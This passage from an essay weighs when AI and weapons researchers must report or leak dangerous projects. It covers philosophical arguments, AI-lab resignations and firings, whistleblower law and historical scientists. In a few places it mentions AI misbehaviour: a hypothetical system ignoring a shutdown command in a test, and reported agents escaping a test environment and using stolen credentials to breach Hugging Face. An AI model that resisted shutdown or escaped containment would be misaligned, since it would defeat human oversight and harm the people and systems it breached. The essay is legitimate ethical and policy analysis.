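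An advantage of this view is that it also puts duties on the institution. If reporting is an ordinary part of the work, the institution should provide a safe way to do it, and an employer that punishes people for reporting is obstructing a duty it gave them. The view works best for reports inside an institution that is basically sound. It helps less when someone's superiors all support the project, and hardly at all when the office itself exists to serve repression.

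### Who decides what stays secret?

Disclosing a state secret may also take a decision away from the public. In a democracy, voters choose the government that decides what to classify, under laws their representatives passed. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls unauthorised disclosure of classified information "political vigilantism", because the leaker crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. She thus appears to usurp legitimate state powers and flout democratic authority.

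Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who has written on state secrecy, has a related worry that leakers appoint themselves judges of what the public should know, usually after seeing only some of the relevant information, and that the public cannot easily check their judgment or motives. He therefore wants leakers to identify themselves. This would make them easier to hold to account but remove their best protection, so the most defensible kind of leak may also be the riskiest for the leaker.

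Delmas does not think the wrong lies in breaking a promise of secrecy, since a promise to conceal a serious crime has little moral force. Nor does she think it lies in damaging trust in the government, because a government that hides abuses may not deserve trust. Her objection is about who has the authority to decide, and she thinks other considerations can override it. She gives three conditions:

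- the state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a program or policy that the public ought to know about and debate;
- the leaker has tried lawful ways to make the information public, unless there is reason to think they would be useless;
- she takes serious precautions to limit the harm, including editing the material and choosing carefully who receives it.

Delmas offers these as constraints that hold other things being equal, not as a strict test. She thinks Edward Snowden could reasonably skip the lawful routes, because four earlier whistleblowers at the US National Security Agency had used them and the government had retaliated against them. She also approves of how he worked with journalists, who edited the documents before publishing them.

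One objection is that the leaker still decides for herself whether the public ought to know. Delmas answers that past leakers have mostly revealed secrets that were hard to justify keeping, and that people are also entitled to judge whether a law deserves to be obeyed. This is reassuring about past cases, but less so about a researcher who sincerely believes her project is dangerous when most of her equally well-informed colleagues disagree.

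Judit's project probably meets the condition about subject matter. Voters have a strong claim to know that their government plans to give an AI system wide control over military networks, even if they don't need to know how it works. The condition about limiting harm is harder to meet. The technical details that would convince other experts of the danger might also help another country build the same system, so she may have to leave out her best evidence.

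The democratic objection is much weaker if Judit takes her concerns to an inspector or a parliamentary committee with the authority to see secrets, because she then gives the decision to people the democracy chose to make it. A duty to expose a program is therefore easiest to defend when it means going to overseers first. She has to justify a leak to the press separately, usually by showing that the overseers failed or would have failed.

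In the closed state, the objection nearly disappears. Delmas holds that tyrannical states cannot create a duty to respect their allocation of power, and that disclosure in undemocratic states may need no special justification. Judit would then have more moral freedom to publish the plans than she has in the democracy. She would also face much worse punishment, so as a bystander she would rarely have a duty to publish them.

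### A newcomer and a designer

Suppose Judit declined her post in the democracy after reading the plans, while her colleague Renata spent six years designing the system and has just resigned. Both now believe the system could escape human control. They could expose it by reporting confidentially to an inspector, by testifying openly to a parliamentary committee, which would end their careers in AI, or by leaking to a newspaper, which would put them in prison. Each option would have the same consequences for Judit as for Renata.

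Barry and Øverland measure such losses in units of well-being and suppose that an innocent bystander must give up as many as 10 to save a life. To use invented figures, say Judit would lose 6 units by making the report, 15 by testifying and 60 by leaking. She has to make the report, since 6 is less than 10. Testifying or leaking would be admirable, but she doesn't owe either.

Two years ago, Renata watched the system ignore a shutdown command in a test. She understood what it meant and could have sent the record to the inspector, which would have required her to bear 1 unit, but she kept quiet. Barry and Øverland call the gap between what a person was required to bear and what she would have borne in a rescue an assistance shortfall. Renata's was 10 − 1 = 9 units. Under the simplest rule, this is added to her original limit, so she must now bear up to 10 + 9 = 19 units. That limit is high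 enough to require her to testify, although Judit may decline to.

Barry and Øverland consider the simple sum too crude, and often too low. They imagine a man who could save a drowning child by pressing a button within reach but prefers to keep drinking his tea. The sum would only double what he owes later, which they find much too lenient. But a person who tried to help and failed through no fault of her own does not owe more because of the failure. If Renata had sent the record and the inspector had lost it, the loss would not raise her limit.

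Renata would have a poor defence if she said that she had always meant to report the test once her shares vested, because her delay gave the project two more years. Barry and Øverland allow a rescuer to wait if waiting adds nothing to the danger, though even then they think he must bear more of the burden later.

So far, the calculation has counted only Renata's silence, and a cleaner who had seen and understood the same test would have the same duty. But Renata also built the system, and if she was reckless in doing so, her contribution raises her limit too. Barry and Øverland give no figure for how far, and the example does not settle it. If her limit rose to 40, she still would not have to leak and go to prison, but at 70 she would, provided the leak met conditions like Delmas's and the testimony had failed or was sure to fail.

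If Renata had no reason to suspect any danger until last week, she was neither silent nor reckless, and her limit should be much lower. It may still be higher than Judit's, since most people would let others impose more on an innocent contributor than on a bystander, as Barry and Øverland observe.

If Renata knew the risk, we have a further reason to ask more of her. Suppose she should have given up her career six years ago rather than design the system. If she could now keep that career by staying silent, she would benefit from having done wrong, while the people she endangered would be worse off. So someone who knowingly built the system should be willing to give up at least roughly as much to expose it as they should have given up to refuse to build it.

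## What do refusal and disclosure cost in liberal democracies?

The experience of AI staff and intelligence workers gives a rough idea of what people in Judit's position face, from losing a salary to spending 18 years in prison.

### Resigning from an AI company

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing its classified AI agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and later messaging the chief executive because nobody else was replying. In his own time he wrote a set of limits for government AI contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. By his account, Google never evaluated the limits, and it signed the agreement after senior managers had insisted that it wouldn't give in. He left and published his account in July, asking among other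 things how colleagues who had signed a pledge could stay. He had been giving up his spare time long before he lost his salary, and the effort was stressful enough that he arranged social support before the lunch with Dean.

Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer mentioned earlier, joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. Biddle reports that she began to doubt the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, its contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military and arms makers. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and she resigned in October. She told colleagues in a letter that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would "definitely be a net evil".

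Both gave up jobs at a leading laboratory, which Liguori had once considered a dream company. It is too early to tell whether they also damaged their careers, but public resignation has become common in the industry. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people publicly leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February, one with a newspaper essay and another with a footnoted two-page letter. An employer who refused to hire such people would turn away a fair number of experienced candidates.

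Researchers can stand to lose more in shares than in salary. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the vested equity he risked by refusing at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He had already earned these shares, whereas a person who resigns normally expects to lose only unvested shares.

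The exit procedure made it hard to refuse to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's reporting that in two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most departing employees signed. When one took legal advice instead, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him it could keep him from selling it.

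After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, and it released them from the promises they had signed. Kokotajlo may have lost nothing in the end, but he had to decide before he knew that. By the standard under which Bob could keep his retirement savings, a bystander would not have had to risk this much. But Kokotajlo had worked for the company whose technology he feared, so he was not quite a bystander.

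Employees who leave without a dispute can also have trouble accessing their money. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who left to start a company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was still locked up and was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. An employee with most of her savings in such shares has a reason to stay on good terms with her employer, even if nobody threatens her.

### Dissenting without leaving

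Staff who stay can sometimes object at little risk, above all in large groups. A company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people for signing a letter, though it can still dismiss one or two of them for another reason. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced systems. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to show that staff could also overrule a senior executive.

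It is often impossible to tell whether an employer has retaliated against someone for raising concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. OpenAI had also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the two men were supposed to have leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that managed more than $1 billion within about a year, so dismissal need not end a career in AI, though very few people can expect to do as well.

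The dispute most relevant to Judit's position began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate for six days. Around the start of October, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

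OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its rules on information, but it gave no details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's public statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

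Korbak reports that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and a guard walked him out. Balesni was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She says she was given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

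Outsiders can't fully check either side's account. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has ordinary reasons to protect. But according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint, as Korbak says. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to give information to outsiders can break a rule about information while doing that job, particularly if managers are still writing the rules.

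Korbak and Balesni thought they had permission to share what they did. If they are right, a researcher can lose her job even for an authorised disclosure, unless the authorisation is clear and preferably in writing. Judit could reduce this risk by asking for written instructions before she speaks to an outside evaluator, though her managers may infer from the request that she has something to say.

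### When the law protects a report

The three researchers probably had no claim as whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who explains that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who report to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect reports to private groups, and he reserves judgment on whether OpenAI acted rightly.

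California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds some protection for staff at companies that build the most capable models. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The danger must be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Judit trains models, so the law may not cover her, though it would cover a colleague who tests the same models for safety. An older California law would still protect her if she reported illegal conduct, but a reckless project may be legal.

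SB 53 is poorly suited to military projects because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. California also cannot authorize its attorney general's staff to read federal secrets. If Judit sent them the classified plans through the channel the state had set up for her, she might commit a federal crime.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. A separate Senate draft would override state AI laws,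 according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed that draft without new whistleblower protections, AI staff in California might have less protection than they do now.

Judit has a protection that most AI staff lack, because her employer has a defence contract. A federal statute, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, forbids defence contractors from punishing employees for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, a defence official who oversees the contract, or a manager whose job is to investigate. If the company retaliates, she can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general and later sue. But the statute doesn't cover intelligence agencies or contractors' work for them, so her rights could depend on which part of the government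 is paying for the model.

These laws don't declassify information, so a researcher on a classified project can use them to report to an overseer with the right clearance, but not to METR or a newspaper.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is more generous in some respects. It protects workers who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since August 2026 these have included breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employer that dismisses such a worker must prove it had another reason. Workers may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. However, the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So Judit, who works on a classified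 military project, would get little protection from either.

### How often employers retaliate

Estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation vary enough to support very different conclusions. *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (Rothschild and Miethe, 1999) found that 69% of the whistleblowers studied had lost their jobs or had to retire. For *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in general. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified, about a third perceived threats or reprisals. In a large survey of Australian public servants, published by A. J. Brown in 2008, 22% of whistleblowers reported bad treatment by managers or colleagues.

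Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers found people. Rothschild and Miethe looked for known whistleblowers, many of them through support organisations, and people seldom approach a support organisation after a report that went well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 employees report something and 100 of them lose their jobs. If researchers reach 60 of those 100 but only 27 of the 900 who kept their jobs, 69% of their sample (60 of 87) will have lost their jobs, although the true rate is 10%.

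General surveys may instead understate retaliation. People who expect severe retaliation often say nothing, so the employees who do report may be the ones with tolerant managers or small complaints. Surveys also count anything respondents regard as reprisal, from a colleague's coldness to dismissal. The figure of about a third is the best starting point for Judit, since it describes people whose employers knew who they were. But it comes from ordinary federal offices, and nobody has a comparable figure for classified AI projects.

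Legal protection often fails to compensate those who do suffer. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly examined the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate fraud. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that the Labor Department investigated and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Weak claims lower these percentages, and employers may settle the strong ones. Even so, an employee who gives up her income has poor odds of winning it back.

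### Reporting secrets to someone with clearance

Staff and contractors of the US intelligence agencies have their own route under a 1998 act. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If the inspector general decides that it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. Otherwise, the employee can still approach the committees after telling the inspector general and following the agency's instructions for doing so securely.

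A serious or flagrant problem counts as an urgent concern, but a difference of opinion about public policy does not. Judit thinks nobody should give an AI system such wide control over military networks, and her managers could call that a policy disagreement. She would do better to report something specific, such as a test in which the system ignored a shutdown command and staff left it out of the record.

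A 2012 presidential directive and later statutes forbid agencies to punish people for using this route. The protection has covered contractors since 2018. But the executive branch does most of the enforcement, so complaints about retaliation usually go to the same branch of government that retaliated.

The largest gap in legal protection concerns security clearances. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base in Washington state after the navy refused him a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employment appeals could not examine whether the refusal was justified. Courts have since applied the decision widely, although they still hear some constitutional claims. An agency may therefore be able to remove a troublesome researcher by withdrawing her clearance, without dismissing her. She then can't do classified work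 for any employer, and she can take her case to inspectors and review panels but seldom to a judge.

### Four people who gave secrets to outsiders

The table shows what happened to four well-known people who went outside official channels, or whom prosecutors accused of doing so.

| Person | What he revealed | Charges | Outcome in court | Later life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Drake, official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Waste and privacy failures in a surveillance program, to a Baltimore newspaper | Ten felonies in 2010, five of them under the Espionage Act | Guilty plea to one misdemeanour in 2011; a year's probation and 240 hours of community service | Lost his career and worked in an Apple shop |
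| Daniel Hale, former US Air Force analyst and later a contractor | Documents on drone killings, to The Intercept | Five felonies in 2019 | Guilty plea to one Espionage Act count; 45 months in prison in 2021 | Left prison in 2024 |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Mass surveillance programs, to several newspapers | Three felonies in 2013, each carrying up to ten years | No trial | In Russia since 2013, and a Russian citizen since 2022 |
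| Mordechai Vanunu, Israeli nuclear technician | Photographs and details of Israel's secret weapons plant, to the *Sunday Times* | Treason and espionage | 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement | Free since 2004, but under a ban on leaving Israel |

The case harmed Drake more than his sentence suggests. Before he spoke to a reporter, he had complained to his superiors, to the Defense Department's inspector general and to Congress. FBI agents searched his house in 2007, prosecutors charged him in 2010, and he faced up to 35 years in prison until the case collapsed just before trial. He says he gave the reporter nothing classified, and the government charged him with keeping secret documents, not with passing them on. The judge criticised the government for making him wait so long. A researcher who follows the rules for years and then speaks carefully to one journalist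 could suffer in the same way without going to prison.

Hale's case is closer to what Judit could expect if she copied the plans and gave them to a newspaper. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for each count of giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant meant to help an enemy, and courts have not let defendants argue that the public should have been told. Hale told the judge that he had acted out of conscience over the drone killings, which could affect the length of his sentence but was not a defence to the charge.

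Snowden avoided prison by going abroad, but he ended up living in a country where he had not planned to stay, with no safe way home. In 2020 a US appeals court found that the bulk collection of telephone records he had revealed was unlawful. The ruling did not remove the charges against him, so someone who exposes a program can face the same penalty even after a court confirms they were right about it.

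Israel has elections and independent courts, but its agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and shipped him home, where a court tried him in secret. Since his release, the government has repeatedly renewed restrictions on his travel and contact with foreigners, and he has gone back to prison for breaking them. When a state considers a secret vital to its survival, exposing it can be almost as dangerous in a democracy as in a closed state. A government might come to see its most powerful AI systems as equally vital.

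These men are famous partly because of what happened to them, so they are a biased sample too. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen counted only about a dozen US prosecutions for leaks to the media since 1917, although officials in Washington leak all the time. Most of those officials are senior, or leak with a superior's tacit approval, or are one of many people who could have been the source. Judit's chance of prosecution would be much higher than the average leaker's, because she is junior, disapproves of the project and may be one of a few dozen people who have read the plans.

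### Britain and the European Court of Human Rights

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison for unauthorised disclosure. Members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing anything about their work without permission, even if it harms nobody. For other officials and for government contractors, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging. Employment law does not protect a disclosure as whistleblowing if making it is a crime.

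The 1989 act contains no public-interest defence. David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, had told a newspaper about what he considered the service's misconduct. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he could not argue that his disclosures served the public, reasoning that he could have asked for permission to disclose and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to six months in prison. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, recommended creating a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate complaints. Parliament replaced Britain's older espionage laws in 2023 but did not add the defence to the 1989 act.

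People in Britain and most other European countries can also appeal to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the head of a prosecutor's press office had lost his job for giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a case. The court found that the dismissal violated his freedom of expression. It considered six matters, which it restated in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023):

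- whether the person had other effective channels for the disclosure;
- whether the information was authentic;
- whether she acted in good faith;
- how much the public interest favoured disclosure;
- how much damage the disclosure did;
- how severe the penalty was.

Raphaël Halet of the accounting firm PwC gave a journalist 16 documents about multinational companies' taxes. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, although the tax arrangements were largely legal. The European Court of Human Rights decided by twelve votes to five that even this small criminal fine violated his rights. It held that disclosures can serve the public interest when the conduct they reveal is lawful but reprehensible, or when the public has good reason to debate it. This would help Judit a good deal, because her project may be legal. If she had kept no documents, her weakest point would be showing that her information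 was authentic.

The test extends to secret services. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the court sided with an intelligence officer who had received a suspended prison sentence for revealing illegal telephone tapping. But the court usually rules years after the event, and it awards only a finding of a violation and some money. Moldova gave Guja his job back after the judgment and dismissed him again within weeks. He won a second judgment in 2018, fifteen years after the original leak.

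### What a public-interest defence would change

A public-interest defence would let someone on trial for disclosing secrets argue that the public's need to know outweighed the damage. Boot argues for such a defence in *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2019). The defence would make most sense as a justification, whereas a pardon or a light sentence is closer to an excuse.

Canada has a narrow public interest defence for people permanently bound to secrecy. The defendant must have disclosed the information to reveal an offence that someone had committed, or was about to commit, in the course of official duties. She must normally have gone first to a senior official and then to a review body, unless there was no time to prevent death or serious injury. The court weighs the public interest only if she meets these conditions. Judit would probably fail the first, since building a reckless system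 is not in itself an offence. The defence would help her only if it covered grave dangers as well as crimes.

Such a defence would deal with only some of the costs:

| Cost | How likely it is | Effect of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and unvested shares after resigning | Certain, until she finds other work | None |
| Vested shares | Possible, depending on the contract | None |
| Reprisals after an authorised report | Possible; perhaps one in three if others know who reported | None |
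| Job and clearance after an unauthorised leak | Nearly certain once the employer identifies her | None |
| Investigation, legal fees and years of waiting | Likely once the government identifies her | Little, though it might discourage weak prosecutions |
| Conviction and prison | Possible, and likely if she copied documents | Removed if the court accepts the defence |
| Exile | Possible | Removes one of the main reasons to flee |

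Drake might have gained little from a public-interest defence, because he avoided prison anyway and had already lost his career. Hale could have used it to explain his reasons to a jury. Snowden has said he would return to the United States if he could make this argument at trial. The defence would have been of doubtful use to Vanunu, because a court sitting in secret would have had to find that the public should know about nuclear weapons whose existence Israel did not admit.

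The defence could encourage disclosures by people who are sincere but wrong, though this risk is modest if the defendant still has to convince a court and goes to prison when she fails. A more practical difficulty is that the government may have to reveal further secrets to show how much damage she did, so courts would need closed hearings.

The defence could also change what some people are obliged to do. In the earlier example of Judit and Renata, a person who testifies loses 15 units of well-being and one who leaks loses 60, so prison accounts for 45 of the 60. Suppose the defence reduces a leaker's chance of prison from 90% to 30%. The expected loss then falls from 15 + 0.9 × 45 = 55.5 units to 15 + 0.3 × 45 = 28.5. That is still above Judit's limit of 10, but if Renata's limit is 40, she would now have to leak, provided that testimony had failed and the leak met conditions like Delmas's.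 The percentages are guesses, and some people would say that nobody has to accept even a 30% chance of years in prison. But if expected losses are what count, a state that adopts the defence makes disclosure safer for everyone and makes it harder for the people most responsible for the danger to justify staying silent.

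## What did refusal cost scientists under dictatorships?

Dictatorships have imprisoned, tortured and exiled scientists who worked on weapons, but seldom just for refusing to build one. In most of the famous cases, the scientist had offended the regime in another way, such as quarrelling with a powerful official or associating with people at his mosque whom the regime distrusted. Judit, in the closed state, would therefore have few precedents for what might happen if she refused the work but did nothing else to offend the regime.

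### Party membership and weapons work in Nazi Germany

The physicist Max von Laue, who won the 1914 Nobel Prize, opposed the Nazis more openly than almost any other scientist who stayed in Germany. He never joined the party. In September 1933 he opened a physics congress by comparing the campaign against Einstein's theory of relativity with the Church's condemnation of Galileo. A few months later he helped keep Johannes Stark, a Nazi physicist, out of the Prussian Academy of Sciences. Stark took an advisory post away from him, and officials reprimanded him for an obituary of Fritz Haber, a chemist of Jewish descent who had left the country. But Laue kept his chair in Berlin until 1943, when he agreed to retire a year early.

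Fritz Strassmann, a young chemist with no reputation, suffered much more for a similar refusal. In 1933 he resigned from the Society of German Chemists because the Nazis had taken control of it. After that he could not get a job in industry or the qualification he needed to become a professor. He had very little money until the chemist Otto Hahn and the physicist Lise Meitner found him a post at half pay. In 1938 he and Hahn discovered the splitting of uranium, which led to nuclear weapons. During the war he and his wife risked their lives by hiding a Jewish woman in their flat.

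It is unclear whether these men refused weapons work, though they are often remembered as scientists who refused to serve Hitler. Laue took no part in the German uranium project, even though Werner Heisenberg and other colleagues did and the army had taken over his institute. But it isn't clear that anybody ordered him to join. Strassmann did contribute, because Hahn's institute studied fission products for the project. So a scientist could stay out of the party and still do research that interested the army, which may be partly why the regime tolerated his politics.

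Hans Ferdinand Mayer exposed German weapons while still working for a military supplier, the electrical company Siemens, where he ran a research laboratory. On a business trip to Norway in November 1939, he typed two anonymous letters and posted them to the British embassy. The letters, now known as the Oslo Report, described radar, torpedoes and rocket research, among other things. Some British officials suspected a trick, but the information helped Britain develop defences against German radar and navigation beams.

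Mayer went home and returned to his job. In 1943 the Gestapo arrested him for listening to the BBC and criticising the regime, and he spent the rest of the war in concentration camps. The Gestapo would almost certainly have killed him for the letters, but it never found out about them. He had written them abroad and left them unsigned, and he kept his authorship out of the newspapers for the rest of his life. His case doesn't show that leaking was safe, because anyone the Gestapo caught before their letters arrived would be much harder to find in the histories.

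### Did Kapitza object to the bomb or to Beria?

In 1945 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza ran an institute in Moscow and a government department that produced oxygen for industry. After the United States bombed Hiroshima that August, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, who had long headed his secret police, in charge of a committee to build a Soviet atomic bomb. Kapitza and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, were the only scientists among its nine members.

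Kapitza asked Stalin twice that autumn to let him leave the committee. Stalin released him in December, and in August 1946 Kapitza lost his institute and his department. Western reporters later heard that he had refused to work on nuclear weapons. JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeats a New York Times story that he had insisted on judging the direction of his research for himself.

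Kapitza's letters to Stalin give little support to this story. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) describes how he complained in October that Beria was rude, and argued that the state should honour scientists as it had once honoured the patriarchs of the Church. In November he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also wanted a two-year plan, a single method instead of the several that Kurchatov was trying, and a rule that administrators' orders needed a scientist's signature. He wrote that he felt responsible for the project but had "no power to do things my way". Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitza was threatening to resign to gain more control, and perhaps to take command.

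It seems most likely that Kapitza objected to Beria and to his own lack of power. A secret moral objection to the bomb would not explain why he advised Stalin on building it more quickly and cheaply, or why, after his disgrace, he tried to interest Stalin in the military uses of his new research. His son, interviewed by PBS, also attributed the dismissals to trouble with Beria. Kapitza may still have had doubts that he never wrote down. His silence about the morality of the bomb proves little, because it would have been unwise to tell Stalin that the bomb was immoral.

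Even so, Kapitza's case is evidence of what it cost to leave the Soviet bomb project. Stalin did not punish him immediately, and in April 1946 sent him a friendly note suggesting that they might meet. A month later, the government ordered a commission that had just approved his latest oxygen machine to review all his oxygen work, and added three engineers he regarded as opponents. The commission found German machines more economical. Officially, he lost his posts for building inefficient equipment and ignoring foreign designs. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria was probably behind Kapitza's fall, but has no document that proves it.

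Kapitza never went to prison for this. He moved to his country house and did small experiments there. He also held posts at Moscow University until January 1950, when he apparently lost the last of them for missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, had carried out the order to dismiss Kapitza from his institute, but a year later privately asked another institute to hire him. Stalin died in 1953, his successors arrested Beria, and by 1955 Kapitza was running his old institute again.

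### Sakharov dissented after building the bomb

Andrei Sakharov began work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and did as much as anyone to make it possible. At the time he thought his country needed the weapon to balance American power. In the late 1950s he estimated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people, and he began to argue against testing. The government tolerated his objections while he made them privately, and in 1962 it gave him its highest civilian honour for the third time.

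In 1968 the Soviet government removed the physicist Andrei Sakharov from secret work after his essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West appeared abroad. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan to foreign reporters, it exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He went on hunger strike there on behalf of relatives, and lived under police guard for almost seven years until Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow.

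Kozhevnikov thinks Kapitza lasted longer within the system because he wrote only about science and how to organise it, while Sakharov openly discussed politics. Kapitza also wrote to officials in private, so it is hard to say whether his choice of subject or his privacy helped him more. The two men held different opinions, but Kapitza refused to sign a letter in which other academicians condemned Sakharov, and in 1980 he asked the head of the KGB to let Sakharov continue his research.

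Sakharov's eminence probably protected him when he dissented, but by then the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb, and he could no longer change that by refusing to work. A researcher who plans to build the weapon first and dissent once she is too eminent to imprison could have the same problem.

### Two scientists and the Iraqi bomb

Iraq offers a closer comparison, because the same man asked two colleagues to build the same weapon. Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist, and Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist, were friends of the same age who held senior posts at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. The table shows how Saddam Hussein's regime treated them, according to *The Achilles Trap* (Coll, 2024).

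| Date | Al-Shahristani | Jafar |
|---|---|---|
| December 1979 | Police arrest him over contacts with the Dawa Party, an underground Shia movement, and torture him for 22 days | Writes to Saddam on his friend's behalf and sends his own sons to school in England |
| Early 1980 | Begins a life sentence in Abu Ghraib prison | Police arrest him, apparently because of his letters, but do not beat him |
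| Mid-1980 | Under house arrest, refuses when Saddam's half-brother Barzan asks him to develop a nuclear weapon | Tells Barzan that he has no experience in the field, then decides to cooperate and begins reading about it under house arrest |
| Summer 1981, after Israel bombs the Tuwaitha reactor | Shows no interest in the work, and guards return him to Abu Ghraib | Agrees to go back to work, and Saddam promises him whatever he needs |

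In Coll's account, the regime tortured al-Shahristani months before Barzan asked him to help build the bomb. The interrogators wanted him to confess to working with the Dawa Party. They also offered to free him if he accused Jafar of helping to sabotage reactor parts in France, but he refused. Journalists often say instead that the regime tortured him for refusing to build the bomb, as the presenter does in CNN's *Interview with Hussain Al-Shahristani* (2003).

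Al-Shahristani may have refused earlier. *Iraq's chamber of horrors* (Fisk, 1997) reports that when Saddam ordered his scientists to start weapons work in 1979, al-Shahristani objected that it would violate the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He had also protested to colleagues about the arrest and execution of Shia Muslims. His objection to the bomb could have made the regime more suspicious of him, but the questions he remembers from his interrogation were about religion and politics.

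With his later refusal, Al-Shahristani mainly gave up a way out of prison. Barzan had given him a comfortable house and a cook, but after refusing he went back to a cell and spent about a decade in solitary confinement. He believed that Saddam would use any such weapon on Iraqis before anyone else. Kobayashi (2024), in *Interview with Hussain Al-Shahristani*, quotes him as saying that "the choice is simple" between one's own life or freedom and the suffering of hundreds of thousands of people. He escaped in 1991, during the American and British air raids on Baghdad, by wearing a police uniform and riding in a security service car.

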